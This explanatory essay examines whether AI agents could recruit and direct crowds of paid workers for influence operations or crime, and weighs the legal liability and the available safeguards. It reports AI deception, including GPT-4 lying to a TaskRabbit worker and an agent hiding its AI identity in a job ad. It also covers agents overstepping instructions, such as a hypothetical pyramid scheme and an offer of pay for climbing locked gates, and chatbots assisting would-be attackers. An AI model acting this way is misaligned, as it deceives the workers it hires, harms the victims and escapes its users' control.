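Influence campaigns have often had little effect. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the material and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They take this as a sign of the limits of human-run campaigns, which they think AI could overcome. AI would certainly have made the posts cheaper to produce, but it is less clear that it would have helped them reach a wider audience, or that a wider audience would have been influenced.

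So far there is little sign of a change. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, and expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI companies' investigations found little evidence that people widely shared the content of AI-powered campaigns. Only about 1% of the posts flagged as misleading on social media were classified as AI-generated, though this figure will miss AI-written text that nobody recognised. After the US midterm elections in November, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use AI.

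A lack of visible damage could also mean that the defences worked. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, credits fact-checkers and others with limiting the harm from hostile deepfakes. It also finds that much of the political use of AI there was not deceptive.

Cost is another reason for doubt. Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertising. This modest advantage depends on counting the chatbot's full effect from their experiments but only 1% of the video's, to allow for people paying less attention at home. The median expert they consulted suggested 14%, which would reduce the video's cost to about $7 per persuaded voter and make the chatbot several times as expensive.

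The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They object that participants in many tests of AI persuasion had nothing to lose, or only part of a bonus they had just received. The same objection applies to Claude's contest with the professional canvassers. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that their predictions about persuasion are already failing or soon will.

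However, an AI system could direct a large crowd with ordinary offers even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion. A requester that offers a fair price for a photograph isn't asking anyone to act against their interests. Russia's recruiters in Ukraine had to contact enough people to find some who would risk prison for a few hundred dollars, but they didn't need superhuman powers of persuasion.

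Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that organisations will give AI systems important work only after the systems have proved reliable in smaller jobs. A careful company would not soon let an agent as forgetful as Luna manage a million people, but criminals may be less careful. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they accept that attackers don't have to wait for slow-moving organisations to adopt AI, and that the transition will not be smooth by default.

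Narayanan and Kapoor's best point about misuse applies to workers as much as to AI models. A model writing a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the harm lies in how somebody combines the email with other steps. The person photographing a shop can't tell what the photo will be used for either. Making models or workers more suspicious would block a lot of honest work, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences at the point where the steps are combined.

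### Favours, political work and crime

How far the cases carry over depends on what people are asked to do. Lawful one-off tasks are the easiest to scale up because they take the worker a few minutes, require little trust and may arouse no suspicion. The estimate suggests that a small company could afford tens of thousands of them, and a large one millions.

Sustained political work is much more expensive. At the $170 a month that a coordinator in Moldova offered for regular posting, 10,000 people would cost $1.7 million a month. If a fifth of them left each month (an assumed rate), the requester would have to find 2,000 replacements. At the acceptance rate for the paid chat, it would need to reach another 226,000 people every month, and probably more, since a job is a bigger commitment than a conversation. Participants may also object to what the organisers want them to post, as some in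 Moldova did.

When a task involves serious crime, very few people accept and many more are likely to report the offer. In Ukraine, the security service's chatbot received about 13 reports for every recruit the service had counted. The two counts cover different periods and some reports were surely mistaken, but the ratio is far higher than for a photo task.

A criminal scheme doesn't need many recruits, so contacting millions of people matters mainly as a way to find the few who will say yes. If one person in 10,000 would commit a serious crime for money, a system that contacted a million people could find a hundred of them. If 1% of the people it contacted reported the offer, there would also be 10,000 reports, so the scheme would probably not stay secret for long. But some of the hundred might act before anyone stopped them.

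Splitting up the work also helps less with such crimes. A system could disguise the search for a target as a series of harmless errands, but somebody still has to start the fire, and that person will usually know what they are doing. The exceptions are people whose handlers lie to them about what they are carrying, as Oleh's did in Ukraine.

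## Who is answerable, and which safeguards exist

If someone carries a bag without knowing that it holds a bomb, English law calls them an innocent agent and treats whoever sent them as the one who committed the crime. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) asks who would be responsible if the sender were an AI agent.

### The innocent agent principle

In a sixteenth-century case, a man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder because his wife, who had handed over the apple, knew nothing about the poison.

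A mistaken belief can protect people too. If burglars tell a photographer that they are making a delivery map and the photographer believes them, the photographer has not knowingly helped with a burglary. In *Johnson v Youden* (1950), the court held that to be convicted of assisting a crime, a person must "at least know the essential matters" that make it one, although courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

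The principle moves responsibility up from the worker to whoever used them. If an AI agent used the worker, responsibility can't stop there, because the law treats the agent as property and property can't have a guilty mind. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the app Replika that he was an assassin, and it replied, "I'm impressed." He was later arrested at a royal residence with a crossbow. The chatbot could not be charged, although Krook points out that a human friend who said such things could be an accessory, because English courts treat even very slight encouragement as enough.

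### When nobody is responsible

Krook introduces three scenarios: an agent breaks the law while pursuing a lawful goal, an anonymous user's intentions are unknown, or a user sets a team of agents to work. He then adds one in which a user openly orders a crime and another in which a group of users shares an agent. The table gives his conclusions.

| Scenario | User | Developer | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
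| Agent exceeds a lawful instruction | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
| User orders a crime | Liable | Possibly, if negligent | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | Not liable | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users instruct the agent | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| User sets up a team of agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

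In his example of the first scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent starts an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to register a company and organise meetings. The user did not want a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the workers may have thought they were helping an ordinary business. If so, nobody is criminally liable, even though the scheme's victims have lost their money.

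Of the 20 outcomes Krook counts, one is a clear case of liability, ten depend on the facts and nine involve no liability. This count makes the liability gap look larger than it is, because five of the nine concern the AI agent itself, once in each scenario. Victims also need only one person to be answerable. Where nobody can identify the user, the problem is often missing evidence rather than a gap in the law, since an unidentified burglar is still guilty of burglary. The first scenario is the real difficulty, though even there a civil court might order the user or developer to pay compensation without finding that anyone intended a crime.

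Two of the rules Krook relies on are out of date. He suggests that users may be liable if they foresaw that their agent might commit a more serious crime than the one they ordered. The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence of intent, which makes it harder to hold users liable. He also says people who assist a crime are generally liable only if it goes ahead. But under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a worker who knowingly helps burglars can commit an offence even if the burglary never happens.

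### Krook's proposals

Krook would make users strictly liable for commonly known risks, so a prosecutor would not have to prove intent or carelessness. He compares an AI agent to a dangerous animal, whose keeper must pay under the Animals Act 1971 for the harm it does. Strict liability would cover some agents that exceed their instructions, but he concedes that a user may have no way of knowing an agent is dangerous until it misbehaves. He also considers making it an offence to deliberately bypass a model's safeguards, which could apply to researchers who do this to find weaknesses.

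Krook proposes strict liability for developers for risks to society as a whole, similar to the rules for chemical companies that pollute rivers. He would also let courts infer a company's state of mind from how it operates, as Australian courts can, so that a company that released an agent without proper testing could count as reckless. He would accept the defence that a user had broken the safeguards only if the safeguards were good and the attack was sophisticated.

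He rejects punishing the agent itself, because its user could simply open a new account and start again.

His proposals for workers are inconsistent. In his introduction and conclusion, he recommends strict liability for both workers and users. In the detailed discussion, he would hold workers liable only if they knew about the crime or failed to take reasonable care, for example by accepting a huge transfer of money without asking why. A duty of care would cover workers who were wilfully blind, but strict liability would also punish those who had taken reasonable care, which would abolish the protection that Saunders's wife had.

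Fining workers who unknowingly help with crimes could ruin the market for honest work. Suppose one photo task in 1,000 helps someone commit a crime, and the courts fine every worker who does such a task $5,000. The average fine is then $5 per task, for a job that pays $2. A sensible worker would refuse all 1,000 tasks, because the notices don't show which one is criminal.

Strict liability would discourage reporting too. Oleh, the young man in Ukraine who found a bomb in his bag, went to the police and was arrested. People would be even less likely to come forward if ignorance were no defence. Krook himself notes that when nobody can find the user, the police have a strong incentive to blame the worker, who may be the only person they can identify.

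It makes more sense to put the heavier duties on developers and users than on workers, because a developer can test a model and a user can limit its spending, while a worker usually sees only a short description of the task. There is still a case for making workers more careful, since it is hard to prove what a worker knew, and anyone caught with a suspicious package can claim they saw no reason to ask questions.

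### Vote-buying, fraud and manipulation

Several existing laws apply whether or not the requester uses AI. In US federal elections, paying for a vote and accepting the payment are both crimes, with a maximum sentence of five years. Moldova also fined people who took money for their votes. Splitting the work into micro-tasks gives people who sell their votes little protection, because they still know that somebody is paying them to vote.

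Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false statement in order to gain something or cause a loss. The law covers a task scammer who has a chatbot tell the lies. It is harder to apply when an AI agent makes up a lie by itself, because there may be no dishonest person to prosecute. GPT-4 made up such a lie when it told a TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment.

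The EU's AI Act addresses manipulation more directly. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The ban applies only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban, with the same harm condition, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

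The burglars' fake delivery map might meet these conditions. The photographers would have refused if they had known the truth, and the article counts harm to other people, such as the shopkeepers. The ban also covers techniques that distort behaviour even if nobody intended it, so it could apply when an agent goes beyond its instructions. It would not cover a requester who openly pays people to commit a crime, because nobody is deceived, but ordinary criminal law would apply.

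It is less clear what happens when each action does very little harm. A thousand misleading requests might do significant damage together, though no single one would. Akbulut and colleagues warn that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, which is partly why they chose to measure effects below the Act's threshold.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, gave member states until December 2, 2026 to write new protections for platform workers into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and some already had laws covering parts of the directive. The day before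 the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) counted three countries in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, leaving out Lithuania.

Germany had not published a draft law by late September, according to Eurofound (2026). Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed a law implementing it, so the deadline changed little for most of the EU's roughly 43 million platform workers.

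A one-off task can fall under the directive, which covers work done at a customer's "one-off or repeated" request and mentions micro-task platforms. An AI agent can't be the platform, because a platform has to be a natural or legal person. The duties would fall on the marketplace, or possibly on a company that used an agent to organise paid work. They apply wherever the marketplace or company is based, if the work takes place in the EU.

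Whether RentAHuman qualifies is uncertain. The directive excludes sites that merely advertise offers. To qualify, a platform must play a significant role in matching workers with customers and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. RentAHuman holds payments in escrow, but requesters can choose workers themselves, so a court would have to look closely at how the site operates.

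Even on a platform that clearly qualifies, someone who takes one photograph would probably not become an employee. The directive's presumption of employment applies only where the facts indicate direction and control, and a worker who can ignore every notice is subject to little of either. The presumption also does not apply in criminal cases, so it would not help decide who was responsible for a burglary.

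Self-employed workers do have some rights under automated management. Platforms must tell them what the automated systems monitor and what kinds of decisions those systems make. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), workers can also ask a person to review significant decisions. This would help a worker whose photograph an AI agent had wrongly rejected.

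But these rights concern how a platform treats its workers, not what customers do with the work. A photographer for Premise could learn how the app rated the pictures and still not know that an army wanted them. The directive also covers only paid work, so it would not apply to an assistant that asked its users for favours.

### How AI developers treat manipulation

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm. The company introduced the threshold in 2025 and still labelled it "exploratory" in the April 2026 revision. That revision added lower warning levels for some other dangers, but not for manipulation.

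If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google DeepMind recommends moderately strong security against theft. It considers more expensive security unjustified because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the revision overall but criticises it for relying on the company's own judgement.

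OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), having tracked it as a potentially severe risk in the original version. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The change was part of a wider revision that divided safety experts, according to Fortune (2025). *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that the company did not even keep persuasion as a subject for research.

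The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI narrows this difference. It lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks that signatories must assess for their most capable models, and Google and OpenAI have signed it. But Akbulut and colleagues point out that the code defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes, while their own definition includes failed attempts.

A capability threshold would miss many micro-task schemes. A system that openly pays $2 for a photograph doesn't need to be unusually good at changing people's beliefs, so it could direct a large crowd while scoring well below Google DeepMind's threshold. OpenAI's investigations of how people use their accounts are better suited to finding these schemes, since they can reveal a scheme even when its messages are ordinary. A company can both test a model before release and investigate accounts afterwards,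 so the usefulness of investigations doesn't justify dropping persuasion from the framework.

### Refusals and disclosure

The model that divides a criminal plan into tasks has access to the whole plan, unlike the people it hires, so a refusal does the most good at this stage. But current models can't be relied on to refuse. Krook cites a test in which researchers posed as people planning violent attacks, and eight out of ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses.

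A requester can also divide the plan themselves and ask the model for one harmless notice at a time. Refusing to write those notices would block a lot of honest work too.

Telling workers that the requester is an AI system is less of a burden on honest requesters, though some applicants may lose interest. Luna expected this when it left the information out of its job advertisement. The AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI, unless it is obvious. Disclosure doesn't reveal what a job is for, and even relevant labels may have little influence. In the e-book experiment, labelling the sponsored titles made no clear difference.

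### Identity checks and payment limits

If a marketplace verifies its requesters' identities, the police have somebody to look for, and many of Krook's cases with an unknown user would become cases with a known one, where the law is much clearer. Some researchers propose identifiers that link every agent to a responsible person or company. Krook objects that a user could abandon one identifier and get another, but this is harder if each new identifier requires the same person's documents.

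Forged or borrowed documents remain a problem, as the reporters' altered identity cards in Moldova showed. Honest requesters would lose some privacy and time, and small charities or people without standard documents might not get access at all. A marketplace could reduce this burden by checking only requesters who place large or sensitive orders, but a criminal might then place many small orders.

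Payment limits slow down large schemes. If a new account can spend only $500 a week, a requester who wants $20,000 worth of photographs needs 40 weeks or 40 accounts. An honest mapping company faces the same delay, unless the marketplace checks the company and raises its limit. The limit does not stop someone from paying one person $500 to start a fire.

Spending limits are more useful against an agent that overreaches, since its owner usually wants them to work. The owner could require approval for any payment above $10, which would have caught the offer of $20 for climbing over locked gates. Approval is less useful when an agent makes hundreds of small decisions. Krook warns that reviewing them all would be impractical and that supervisors tend to rely too much on the system they are supposed to check.

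### Pattern detection and information for workers

A platform can also look for suspicious patterns across accounts, but even a filter much better than the simple rules tested on RentAHuman would produce false alarms. Suppose 10,000 customers order photographs of shops, ten of them are burglars, and a detector catches 90% of the burglars while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It flags nine burglars and about 100 honest customers, so the platform has to question about eleven honest customers for every burglar it finds.

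Comparing orders also means examining a lot of private business information. The Platform Work Directive bars automated systems from processing personal data from workers' private conversations, so a platform could search customers' orders for a pattern, but not the private chats where some workers might be discussing what the orders are for.

Workers could judge a job better if its notice named the customer and the intended use. The warnings in Ukraine prompted thousands of reports, although it is hard to tell how many crimes they prevented. Naming customers can spoil a survey or reveal a company's plans, and Premise argued that it could endanger workers. A platform could instead state the type of customer, such as "retailer" or "military", and let workers exclude types they don't want to help. Customers could still lie, so the platform would have to check what they say.

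Giving workers more information also makes them more responsible for the jobs they accept. Someone who accepts a job after reading that it is for an army cannot claim not to have known. But workers learn almost nothing about a particular job from a general warning that customers "may include governments", and a company should not be able to use such a warning to shift the blame.

A company that directed its own users would control most of these safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework relies on background checks and access restrictions to deal with insiders who misuse its models for manipulation. These might stop a rogue employee, but not the company's leaders. Outsiders would need the company's records. Courts can secure this kind of evidence, as a US court did in *The New York Times v Microsoft* when it ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, but somebody has to suspect a scheme before asking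 for it.
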